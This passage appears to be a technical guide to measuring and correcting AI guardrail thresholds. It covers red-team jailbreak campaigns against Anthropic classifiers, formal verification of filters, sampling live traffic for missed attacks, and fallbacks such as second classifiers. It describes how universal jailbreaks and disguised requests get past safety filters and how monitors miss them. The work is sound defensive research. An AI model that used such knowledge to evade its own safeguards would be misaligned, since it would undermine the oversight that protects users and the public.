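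Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can give too high or too low a figure. Sending the same text again to a filter with fixed scores gives the same result, and small variations on one template tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, where 12% of attackers use a method that always works and the rest use methods that never do, the chance of a miss in ten attempts is still 12%. Whenever attackers differ in their chances of success and don't learn as they go, the formula with the average FNR overestimates the chance of a miss.

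Attackers who learn have the opposite effect, because they can use what each block reveals about the filter to change their next attempt. If an attacker's chance of success started at 5% and rose by one point after each failure, the chance of at least one miss in ten attempts would be 63% instead of 40%. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works, reusing it succeeds nearly every time. The 72% estimate is probably too high for an automated script that resends variations of old prompts, and probably too low for a skilled person who adapts. A fixed attack set can't show how far it underestimates the risk from the skilled person.

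### Anthropic's red teaming of four systems

Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system, measures what adaptive attackers can do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest published tests of guardrails. Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. The versions in this study screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

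The team compared four systems:

- The **last-generation system** has one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- The **exchange classifier** reads the response together with the prompt, and guarded Claude Opus 4.
- The **two-stage cascade** sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier, and also guarded Claude Opus 4.
- The **production-grade system** uses a probe on the model's internal activations for the initial screening, and guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5.

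For the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, the team chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For the cascade, they set the classifier that uses more compute to flag 0.1% when used alone, and set the other to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier red teaming. Almost all ordinary conversations are harmless, so fixing the refusal rate nearly fixes the false positive rate. It doesn't limit missed attacks, so red teaming is still needed to check for them.

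Participants received access to the guarded model and eight questions about weapons. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of the information it needed to contain. An answer counted as a success if it included at least half as many of the listed items as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

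The study's main measure is the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The query count includes only users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people using the free access for something else.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
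| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the last-generation system got the system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier succeeded on all eight, after 100 hours. No attack in the programme did so against the cascade or the production-grade system, although the production-grade system alone underwent an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a red team's failure to find an attack is weak evidence that others will also fail.

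The last-generation system refused about twice as much live traffic as the exchange classifier, even though the team had set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A threshold chosen on one collection of conversations can produce a quite different refusal rate on another.

### Why red teaming can't measure a small change

The last-generation system had about twice as many discoveries per query as the exchange classifier, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. Together the two systems had 15 discoveries. If they were equally easy to break, each discovery would have had a 695 / 921 chance, or 75.5%, of being in the last-generation system, because it received that share of the queries. The probability that at least 13 of the 15 would be there is:

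Σ (*k* = 13 to 15) C(15, *k*) × 0.755^*k* × 0.245^(15 − *k*) ≈ 0.25

The one-sided p-value of 0.25 from this conditional exact test means that a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time between equally robust systems. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two discovery rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the last-generation system could be anywhere from twice as hard to break as the exchange classifier to many times easier.

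The same test gives 0.11 when comparing the last-generation system with the cascade and 0.15 when comparing it with the production-grade system. Pooling the three newer systems gives 0.045. This is some, though not strong, evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, because the study's design didn't call for that grouping.

Even these figures assume that queries are independent and the campaigns were alike. One talented participant can make several discoveries, so the true uncertainty is larger. For the cascade and the production-grade system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the grading criteria for test questions, and changed the rewards to favour more universal attacks. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier guarded different models, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that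 robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

Detecting the effect of a looser threshold by counting discoveries would take far more data. Suppose the rate at the old threshold is the exchange classifier's 0.0089 discoveries per thousand queries, and loosening doubles it. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, an operator would need about 54 discoveries in total, or roughly 2 million queries at each threshold. Detecting a 50% rise would take about 7 million queries at each. The rule that leaves out users with few refusals could also exclude some genuine red-teamers from the count, because a looser filter refuses less.

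A better design is to have the red team attack the looser setting and store the guardrail's score for every attempt. The operator can then check which successful attacks the old threshold would have blocked. Those attacks got through because of the change, and even one shows a specific loss that the operator can examine. This design doesn't require comparing two campaigns.

The number of successful attacks that the old threshold would have blocked can overstate the effect of loosening it. Attackers stop once they succeed, so many of their attacks will score just below the new threshold but above the old one. The same people would have kept working against the old threshold and might have succeeded anyway. The stored scores show which attacks the change let through, but not how much harder the old setting would have been to beat.

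The red team should also grade the answers, because disguising a request can make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks, of the kinds that had got past the last-generation system, on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A looser filter may let through less disguised attacks, which would reduce the model's ability less. The harm could then rise even if the number of successful attacks stayed the same.

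### Formal guarantees

A red team can test only the attacks it thinks of. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to prove instead that a classifier blocks everything in a defined region. Their method applies to filters that turn each text into a list of numbers *x*, and then calculate the score from a weight for each number and a constant *b*:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

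Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a score between 0 and 1 and always rises as its input rises. The researchers run known harmful texts through the filter and draw a box around the resulting points. If *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the box in each dimension, the lowest possible score in the box is:

lowest score = σ(Σ min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i) + b)

Each term in the sum uses the side of the box that lowers the score most, so the result is the lowest score at any corner. If that score is above the threshold, the filter blocks every point in the box, and no search or sampling is necessary.

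In an invented example, a filter represents each text as two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and *b* = 0. The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0 to 1 in the second. The worst corner is at 1 and 1, where the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. The proof therefore holds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.8. An operator can raise the threshold only as far as the worst corner's score before losing the guarantee.

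Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text, each at two thresholds. One threshold had the highest Youden index. The other was the lowest score the classifier gave to any of 100 known harmful examples, so that the filter would miss none of them. The false positive rates (FPRs) below follow from the precision and recall the paper reports on those examples and 100 harmless ones.

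| Classifier | Youden threshold | FPR | Threshold at lowest harmful score | FPR | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 6% | 0.13 | 59% | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 25% | 0.15 | 83% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 3% | 0.80 | 3% | 0.003 |

The safety of a threshold set at the lowest known harmful score depends entirely on which harmful examples are known. For BERT and GPT-2, this threshold made the filter block more than half of the harmless texts. On a larger set of 10,000 harmful texts, all three classifiers still scored some below the threshold, so the filter missed them.

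The researchers built their boxes from the larger set, and the proof failed for every classifier at both thresholds. With a single box around all the points, the proof was bound to fail because the box included texts that already scored too low. Scoring the 10,000 texts would have shown the same failure. The researchers also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of points. Clustering can leave out unusual points, so the proof was not bound to fail there, but the worst corner of a box may not correspond to any text a person could write.

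Their other method replaces the boxes with a statistical model of where harmful texts lie, made up of one or more bell-shaped clusters. The method then calculates how much of the modelled distribution scores above the threshold:

| Classifier | Coverage at Youden threshold | Coverage at lowest harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |

Coverage is effectively a prediction of recall, and it is a guarantee only if harmful texts follow the model. The figures give reason to doubt that they do. Raising BERT's threshold from 0.13 to 0.48 lowered its coverage by 45 points, but its recall on the 100 examples fell by 14. GPT-2's coverage fell by 8 points and its recall by 15. BERT's coverage at 0.13 is 100%, yet at least one of the texts used to build the model scored below that threshold, so BERT would miss it.

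Even a successful proof would cover only texts that the filter places inside the region. When the researchers built a box for Llama-3.1-8B from 9,900 harmful texts, it contained only 23% of another 100 harmful texts from the same dataset. A new class of attack could fall even further outside the box. The proof also doesn't check the much larger part of the network that turns a text into numbers, where a disguised request can end up looking harmless. An operator needs access to the filter's weights and internal activations to use the method, which rules out most hosted services.

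## Finding missed attacks in live traffic

Live traffic contains whatever attackers are sending now, including attacks that nobody has collected in a test set. But few live requests have labels, and most of the labels an operator does get are for requests that the filter blocked. This is because users complain when the filter blocks a harmless question and security staff read the requests it flags, but nobody reports the attacks that get through.

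### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than those who test negative to have the definitive examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that examining only the positive cases makes a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look higher than it is.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth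 of those with normal scans. Scaling the biopsy results up to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers that the scan caught and 50 that it missed, so its sensitivity is 57%.

Guardrail operators often check none of the requests that pass. In the million-request example, the looser filter blocks 880 attacks and misses 120. If reviewers label every blocked request and learn of five of the missed attacks by chance, recall will appear to be 880 / 885, or 99.4%, when it is 88%.

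Some tools make it hard to record a missed attack even after someone finds it. In Future AGI's product, reviewers can open a request in the log and mark a check as a false positive or false negative, but only if at least one check fired on that request. They therefore can't use the log entry to report an attack that every check missed. Google Cloud advises operators to let users report content that Model Armor wrongly blocked, and to watch for sudden rises in false positives. It accepts reports of missed attacks through customer support, but someone has to find the attacks first. An operator who relies on this kind of feedback will mostly see reasons to loosen the filter further.

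The operator has to look at traffic that passed, because labelling more of the blocked requests can't put any useful limit on the number of missed attacks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for searches that pick out documents for people to review, and a guardrail divides traffic in the same way. Suppose two services have identical blocked requests, but every request that passed is harmless in one service and an attack in the other. An operator who labels only blocked requests sees the same data in both cases.

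### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, a filter or threshold runs on live traffic and records its decisions without blocking anything. After a move from 0.5 to 0.7, an operator can use it as follows:

1. Enforce the new threshold.
2. For every request, record whether the old threshold would have blocked it.
3. Pick out the requests in the score band, where the two decisions differ.
4. Label a random sample of them.
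5. For each attack in the sample, check how the model answered and what the user did next.

As in a re-test, stored scores are enough for this, but if the filter returns only verdicts, a second copy has to run at the old threshold.

Model Armor's "inspect only" mode can serve as that second copy. Suppose an operator loosens the prompt injection filter from "Medium and above" to "High". The application can send each prompt to two templates, one that blocks at High and one that inspects at Medium and above. The inspecting template logs any violation and lets the prompt continue. Prompts that it flags but the blocking template allows are in the band. Google charges by the token, so screening every prompt twice will cost more.

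Inspect-only mode is useful only if the operator turns on Cloud Logging, Google's log service. Model Armor discards each text after checking it, so if logging is off when the change is made, the operator can't recover the missing days from Model Armor later. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* gives the same requirement for viewing the prompts and responses that Model Armor screens on Google's agent platform. Google describes the mode as logging the violations it finds, so the operator should plan to get requests that neither template flags from the application's own logs.

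The live filter should keep blocking in the meantime. Future AGI recommends switching a misfiring check to "Warn" or "Log" while tuning it, which stops it from blocking legitimate requests but also from blocking attacks. In the million-request example, a filter in either mode would let through all 1,000 attacks instead of 120.

An operator can also try the new threshold in log-only mode before enforcing it, but this is a different test.

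| | Trial before the change | Monitoring after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that blocks | Old | New |
| Threshold that only logs | New | Old |
| Requests in the band | Blocked | Reach the model |
| Main use | Counting attacks the change would let through | Seeing what those attacks do, and whether attackers adapt |

The trial is safer and should come first, because reviewers can label the band before any of its attacks reach the model. But it can't show whether those attacks would have succeeded. The band may also contain several versions of the same request, because people often rephrase blocked requests. And attackers can't exploit a looser setting until it takes effect, so only monitoring after the change can detect whether they do.

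Google Cloud generally advises starting in inspect-only mode and blocking only after studying the logs. That suits a new filter or a stricter setting, where the main worry is blocking too much. After a filter is loosened, the old setting is the one to keep in log-only mode.

### How many requests to review

Reviewers who have time to read 500 requests will find very different numbers of attacks depending on where the requests come from.

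| 500 requests drawn at random from | Requests in total | Attacks among them | Attacks expected in the sample | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score band | 15,055 | 70 | 2.3 | 10% |
| All traffic that passed | 994,125 | 120 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Passed traffic below the band | 979,070 | 50 | 0.03 | 97% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack, reviewers would need to read about 640 requests from the band or about 25,000 from all passed traffic, so it makes sense to start with the band. But the band contains only the newly missed attacks. The other 50 missed attacks also scored below the old threshold, so reviewers can't find them by sampling the band.

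A sample of 500 can show that attacks are getting through but gives only a rough idea of how many. If reviewers find two, the 95% interval for the whole band runs from about 7 attacks to 216. The limit in the example record is 20 extra missed attacks per million requests, which falls inside that interval, so the result doesn't show whether the change exceeds the limit. A sample of 2,000 would contain about nine attacks, and the interval would run from about 31 to 128, all of it above the limit.

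Labelling mistakes can badly distort such small counts. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless request in 200 as an attack, a sample of 500 from the band will contain two or three mislabelled requests, about as many as there are real attacks. A second person should check every request that the first reviewer labels as an attack.

### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem in large lawsuits, where each side must hand over its relevant documents and software selects the ones worth reading from a collection of perhaps millions. The elusion test estimates what the software missed by having someone read a random sample of the documents it discarded. Grossman and Cormack define elusion as the percentage of excluded documents that are relevant in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020), and cite their *Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted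 Review* (2013) for the term.

They also warn against relying on elusion alone. If 1% of the documents are relevant and the software finds none of them, elusion is only 1%, which looks excellent. The guardrail's elusion rises from 0.005% at the old threshold to 0.012% at the new one. Both figures look negligible, but even a filter that blocked nothing would have an elusion of only 0.1%.

The test is much weaker for guardrails than for lawsuits because attacks are rare. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, gives a legal example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents among 1,078 discarded ones, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a sample of 1,600 discarded documents contains no relevant ones, then at most 0.23% of all the discarded documents are relevant, with 95% confidence. But 0.23% of the traffic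 the guardrail passed would be about 2,300 attacks, more than twice as many as the service received.

Calculating recall from elusion also requires an accurate count of the attacks the filter caught. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical review in which sampling only the discarded pile gives an estimated recall of 76%. Also sampling the documents that reviewers had already classified lowers the estimate to 37%, mostly because the reviewers had wrongly rejected many relevant documents. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but courts in two large American cases also refused to accept an elusion sample alone. An operator who made the related mistake of counting all 5,875 blocked requests as caught attacks would calculate a recall of 98%, although only 880 of those requests are attacks.

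### Combining samples

To estimate recall across all traffic, the operator can divide requests into groups, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. Grossman and Cormack recommend four strata for comparing two document reviews: items selected by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Loosening the threshold adds no new blocks, so a guardrail needs only three: requests that both thresholds block, requests that only the old threshold blocks (the band), and requests that both let through.

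If stratum *h* contains *N_h* requests, and reviewers find *k_h* attacks among *n_h* chosen at random, the estimated number of attacks is:

attacks = Σ N_h × k_h / n_h

Each attack that reviewers find counts as *N_h* / *n_h* attacks. This weight is the inverse of the probability that the sample would include a given request, so the method is called inverse-probability weighting. Cronin and Vickers's correction for the cancer scans works in the same way. A likely result for 5,000 reviews would be:

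| Stratum | Requests | Reviewed | Weight | Attacks found | Estimated attacks | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 5,875 | 500 | 11.75 | 75 | 881 | 880 |
| Band | 15,055 | 2,000 | 7.5 | 9 | 68 | 70 |
| Below the band | 979,070 | 2,500 | 392 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Estimated recall is 881 / (881 + 68), or 93%, while true recall is 88%. If reviewers had found one attack below the band, it would have counted as 392 attacks, and estimated recall would have been 66%. The method gives the right number of attacks on average, but a single estimate can be far off when one attack has such a large weight.

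Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in the medical version. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. Operators should therefore report the band's estimate separately, since it measures the effect of the change and is fairly stable. For traffic below the band, an upper limit is better than an estimate of zero, because finding no attacks in 2,500 requests is consistent with up to about 1,170 in the whole stratum.

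Clever sampling can't lower that upper limit much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of labels needed to rule out *m* misses among *N* items grows in proportion to *N* / *m*, even if the reviewer chooses each item after seeing the previous labels. To rule out 100 or more attacks below the band with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to read about 29,000 requests and find no attacks. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls sampling to estimate recall "prohibitively expensive in many settings", because rarer relevant items require a larger sample.

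The reviewers shouldn't know which stratum a request came from or what score the guardrail gave it. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the samples together, because people judge an item differently when they know how it was previously classified.

When relevant items are too rare to find by sampling, Grossman and Cormack suggest searching the discarded items for specific kinds of relevant material. An operator could search passed traffic for encoded text, prompts that resemble known attacks, or techniques that got through in red teaming. These searches may find attacks that a random sample would almost certainly miss. But the operator doesn't know what share of the missed attacks a search finds, so the search results shouldn't go into the weighted estimate.

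### A stronger classifier as first reviewer

A more capable model, too slow or expensive to screen every request live, can check the traffic afterwards and pass suspicious requests to people. Suppose this model catches 80% of the attacks that the filter missed and flags 1% of harmless requests. In the band, it would flag about 206 requests for people to read, including 56 attacks. A random sample of 500 requests from the band would contain two or three attacks. Across all passed traffic, the model would flag about 10,000 requests, including 96 attacks, about 40 of which the old threshold also missed.

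The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of attacks, since about 10,000 requests would be flagged and only 120 are attacks. In theory, the classifier's error rates can correct for this. If *s* is its recall and *f* its false positive rate:

attacks = (flagged − f × total) / (s − f)

With exact rates, the formula gives 120. But if the operator believed the false positive rate was 1% and it was actually 1.02%, the formula would give about 370. Operators are unlikely to know the rate that precisely, so people need to read the flagged requests.

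Human review removes the classifier's false positives but can't recover the attacks it missed. Reviewers would find 96 of the 120 attacks, and the operator could divide 96 by 0.8 to estimate the total. This works only if the classifier's recall is also 80% on attacks that got past the filter. The operator will probably have measured recall on known attacks, and if the classifier and the filter had similar training, they may overlook the same disguises. If recall on the missed attacks were 40%, reviewers would find 48, and dividing by 0.8 would give 60, half the true number. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the medical equivalent, in which an imperfect reference test introduces its own bias.

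People should therefore also read a random sample of what the classifier cleared. In a June 2026 legal study by the law firm Redgrave, which ACEDS describes, the software reported 100% recall because an elusion sample of its discarded documents contained nothing relevant. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. The elusion test missed relevant documents that human reviewers had wrongly rejected earlier, because those documents were not in the pile it sampled.

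### Evidence that arrives later

Some missed attacks are discovered through their consequences. A user may report abuse, a customer's data may appear where it shouldn't, or someone may post a working jailbreak online. An output filter can provide earlier evidence if it blocks the response to a prompt that the input filter allowed.

When someone reports a missed attack, the operator should check whether the request's stored score falls between the old and new thresholds. Otherwise, the operator could blame the new threshold for an attack that the old one would also have missed.

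Medical studies also use later events when they can't examine everyone. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. For the other 74, researchers relied on whether evidence of a blood clot appeared later. Finding no later evidence is less reassuring for a guardrail, because a successful attack may go unnoticed.

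Reports also take time to arrive, so recent weeks look safer than older ones. To compare periods before and after the change, the operator should give each period the same time for reports to come in, such as 30 days.

### When to revert

The operator should decide before the change what would cause a return to the old threshold. For the example service, the list might be:

| Trigger | Response |
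|---|---|
| One attack in the band gets seriously harmful help from the model | Revert immediately |
| Reviewers confirm six or more attacks among 2,000 requests from the band | Revert |
| One account sends many requests in the band | Review the account the same day |
| Logging stops | Revert until it works again |

The figure of six comes from the limit of 20 extra missed attacks. If the band contained exactly 20, a sample of 2,000 would include six or more about 4% of the time. With the actual 70, it would do so about 92% of the time. Finding fewer than six doesn't prove that the change is within the limit. Even finding none wouldn't prove it at 95% confidence, because the sample would miss all 20 attacks about 6% of the time. An operator who wants that confidence before keeping the new threshold would need about 2,100 reviews with no attacks.

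Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If the service receives a million requests a week and the band always contains exactly 20 attacks, 13 weekly checks have about a 42% chance of setting off the trigger at least once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the operator to fix the rule before seeing any labels, and to account for any repeated checks in it. They also require fresh labels after each redesign, including each new choice of threshold.

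The size of the band is a weak trigger. If attackers learned to exploit the looser setting and attacks in the band rose from 70 to 700, the band would grow by only about 4%. Counting band requests by account would reveal a persistent attacker sooner, unless the attacker spread the attempts across many accounts.

### Privacy and what to keep

Finding missed attacks this way requires keeping requests that the filter let through, nearly all of which are harmless. In a sample of 500 from the band, about 498 are harmless, and some may contain medical details or company secrets. With Model Armor, the customer's logging settings determine what the log keeps and for how long. An entry may contain only metadata or a snippet, which may be too little to tell whether a prompt is an attack.

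The service can store less text by choosing the sample as requests arrive. The example design samples about 9% of blocked requests, 13% of the band and 0.26% of everything else, for a total of 5,000 texts. The service can delete the other 995,000 texts and keep only their scores, the filter version and an ID. The operator can still calculate the weights, and can look up a request's score if an abuse report arrives months later. But the text of a reported request will usually be gone. A single message also may not be enough to recognise an attack that builds up over a conversation.

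The sample also excludes all requests from customers who opt out of logging. Weighting can't correct for this, so the estimates describe only customers who allow logging. Attackers have good reason to prefer accounts without logging, so the operator may want to keep the old threshold for those accounts.

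## Closing the gap without restoring the false positives

If a re-test shows that the looser threshold misses too many attacks, the simplest response is to restore the old one. In the million-request example, that would stop 70 more attacks but block another 14,985 harmless requests. The operator loosened the filter to avoid those false positives, so it is worth checking whether something else can stop the attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests.

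Every threshold for the same filter lies on the same ROC curve. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better curve, and therefore information that the filter's current score doesn't contain. That information could come from knowing who sent the request, from a second classifier, or from retraining the filter on its mistakes. Another option is to have a weaker model answer flagged requests, which leaves both error rates unchanged but makes each false positive less disruptive.

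| Response | Effect on the trade-off | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revert, fully or partly | Moves along the same curve | False positives return |
| Set thresholds by category or user group | Better overall if attacks are concentrated in some groups | More slices to test, and a trusted group that attackers may join |
| Send the score band to a second classifier | Better overall if the two make different mistakes | Computing, delay and some false positives |
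| Retrain the filter | New curve, which may be better or worse | Labelling, time and a complete re-test |
| Answer from a less capable model | Same curve, cheaper false positives | Attackers still get some help |

### Reverting in full or in part

Fully reverting to the old threshold is quick, and the operator already knows roughly how it performs. Reverting makes sense as a stopgap while the operator prepares a slower fix, and as an immediate response if a missed attack has done serious harm.

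Lowering the threshold partway can keep much of the benefit. Suppose the operator raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, and 12 of the band's attacks and 7,500 of its harmless requests score below 0.6. Moving the threshold back to 0.6 keeps half of the reduction in false positives but only a sixth of the new misses. A real filter may not have such a middle setting. It depends on where the attacks fall in the band, which the operator can check using the stored scores from the re-test.

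How quickly to act depends on what the missed attacks give an attacker. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and an operator could use its four questions to sort new misses:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
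- How easily can someone obtain the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational only. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is an early draft and covers only cybersecurity.

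### Separate thresholds for categories and user groups

The 70 attacks in the band probably aren't spread evenly across users. Suppose accounts less than a month old send 60 of them but only 3,000 of the band's harmless requests. The operator can return those accounts to the old threshold and keep the looser one for everyone else. This stops the 60 attacks and adds 3,000 false positives, or 50 per attack stopped, compared with 214 for a full revert. The service then has 7,995 false positives and still misses 60 attacks, which no single threshold in the example achieves.

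The same filter can do better this way because the age of an account is evidence that the text doesn't contain. A filter that reads only the text can't distinguish a penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with permission, from a criminal who sends the same words. The distinction depends on who the person is and what they are authorised to do. Anthropic therefore offers vetted security and life-science professionals more permissive filters through verification programmes.

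Vetting has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type that they have permission. It also takes staff time, and an attacker who steals a vetted account or obtains one dishonestly gets the looser threshold. Account age is an even weaker check, since an attacker can wait a month. Each group also needs its own re-test.

Categories of request can also have different settings. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories and described the following treatment for Claude Fable 5, the general-purpose model it released in June 2026:

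| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis | Allow, apart from mistakes |

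"Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Varying strictness by category lets an operator concentrate false positives where a missed attack would do the most harm. But attackers can disguise a request from a strict category as one from a lenient category, so the re-test should include these attacks.

### Sending the score band to a second classifier

Instead of deciding every text in the band the same way, the operator can ask a second classifier. The arrangement for the example service would be:

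1. If the filter scores a text below 0.5, let it through.
2. If the score is 0.7 or higher, block it.
3. If the score is in between, let the second classifier decide.

The second classifier processes only 15,055 of the million requests (1.5%), so it can be much slower and more expensive than the filter. If it costs 50 times as much per text, total screening costs rise by about 75%. It adds no delay to requests outside the band.

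Suppose the second classifier catches 90% of the band's attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of its harmless texts. It would then stop 63 of the 70 attacks and produce about 749 false positives, or 12 per attack stopped. Blocking a random 90% of the band would also stop 63 attacks on average, but it would produce about 13,500 false positives. The second classifier produces fewer because it uses information that the first filter doesn't.

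Letting the second classifier also overrule blocks on texts that score above 0.7 would be a mistake. With the same error rates, it would let through about 4,745 harmless requests, but also 88 of the 880 attacks the filter catches there, which is more attacks than the original change let through. Sending it texts that score slightly below 0.5 is more promising, because they may include some of the 50 attacks that the old threshold also missed. However, each extra 10,000 harmless texts would add 500 false positives, so the operator should first find out how many attacks score in that range.

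#### Correlated errors

The 90% in this calculation must be the recall on attacks in the band, to which the first filter gave uncertain scores. The second classifier can miss the same attacks as the first if the two were trained similarly, as can a stronger classifier that reviews logged traffic.

A second classifier with 90% recall overall might perform like this:

| Score from the first filter | Attacks | Caught by the second classifier | Recall |
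|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 880 | 843 | 96% |
| In the band | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Most of the attacks it catches are ones it doesn't need to check. In the band, it recovers 42 attacks instead of 63, which leaves 28 extra misses, above the example's limit of 20.

False positives have the same problem, because harmless texts in the band tend to be the ones that resemble attacks. Google DeepMind's Gemini probe, for instance, flagged security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. If the second classifier wrongly blocks 20% of the band's harmless texts instead of 5%, it adds 2,997 false positives, and the number of false positives per recovered attack rises from 12 to 71. This is still well below 214, so the second classifier remains useful, but it no longer meets the limit on its own.

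| Response, per million requests | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 0.7 | 4,995 | 120 |
| Revert to 0.5 | 19,980 | 50 |
| Revert partly, to 0.6 | 12,480 | 62 |
| Revert to 0.5 for new accounts only | 7,995 | 60 |
| Second classifier, as hoped | 5,744 | 57 |
| Second classifier, correlated errors | 7,992 | 78 |

In the extreme case, both classifiers rate exactly the same texts as suspicious, so adding the second has the same effect as moving the first one's threshold, but is slower.

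The remedy is to test the second classifier on texts from the band. The re-test on 1,000 known attacks already found 70 that fall in the band. If the second classifier catches 63 of them, the 95% interval for its recall is 81% to 95%. That is entirely above the 71% (50 of 70) needed to stay within the limit, so the classifier would convincingly pass for attacks of those kinds. Running it on a sample of harmless texts from the band gives an estimate of its false positive rate.

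Two classifiers should make less similar errors if they use different evidence. The first might read only the latest prompt, while the second reads the whole conversation or the model's draft answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, describes a cyber filter that combines two kinds of evidence. A probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes any conversation that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block.

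Unlike in the example, the probe's first job in this design is to identify a subject, so it can pass harmless cyber questions to the next stage without blocking anyone. An operator who builds a cascade from scratch can likewise make the first stage very sensitive, because a false alarm there adds computing time instead of causing a refusal. Results for the Gemini probes and Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers suggest that such cascades can improve the trade-off.

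The operator also has to decide what happens when the second classifier is down. Blocking the band is the safer default because it restores the old threshold, whereas letting it through leaves only the new, looser one.

### Retraining the filter

A second classifier corrects some of the first filter's mistakes after they happen, while retraining tries to stop the filter from making them. The operator trains the filter on the attacks found by re-tests, red teams and live sampling, together with the harmless texts from user complaints. If people disagree about what should count as an attack, the operator first needs to revise the written labeling rules.

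Retraining produces a different filter, so a score of 0.7 may not mean what it meant before. Even if overall recall improves, the new filter may miss a family of attacks that the old one caught. The re-test therefore has to cover the whole attack set. Attacks used in training can't serve as test cases, so the operator should set some aside before training starts, keeping all versions of a template in either the training set or the test set.

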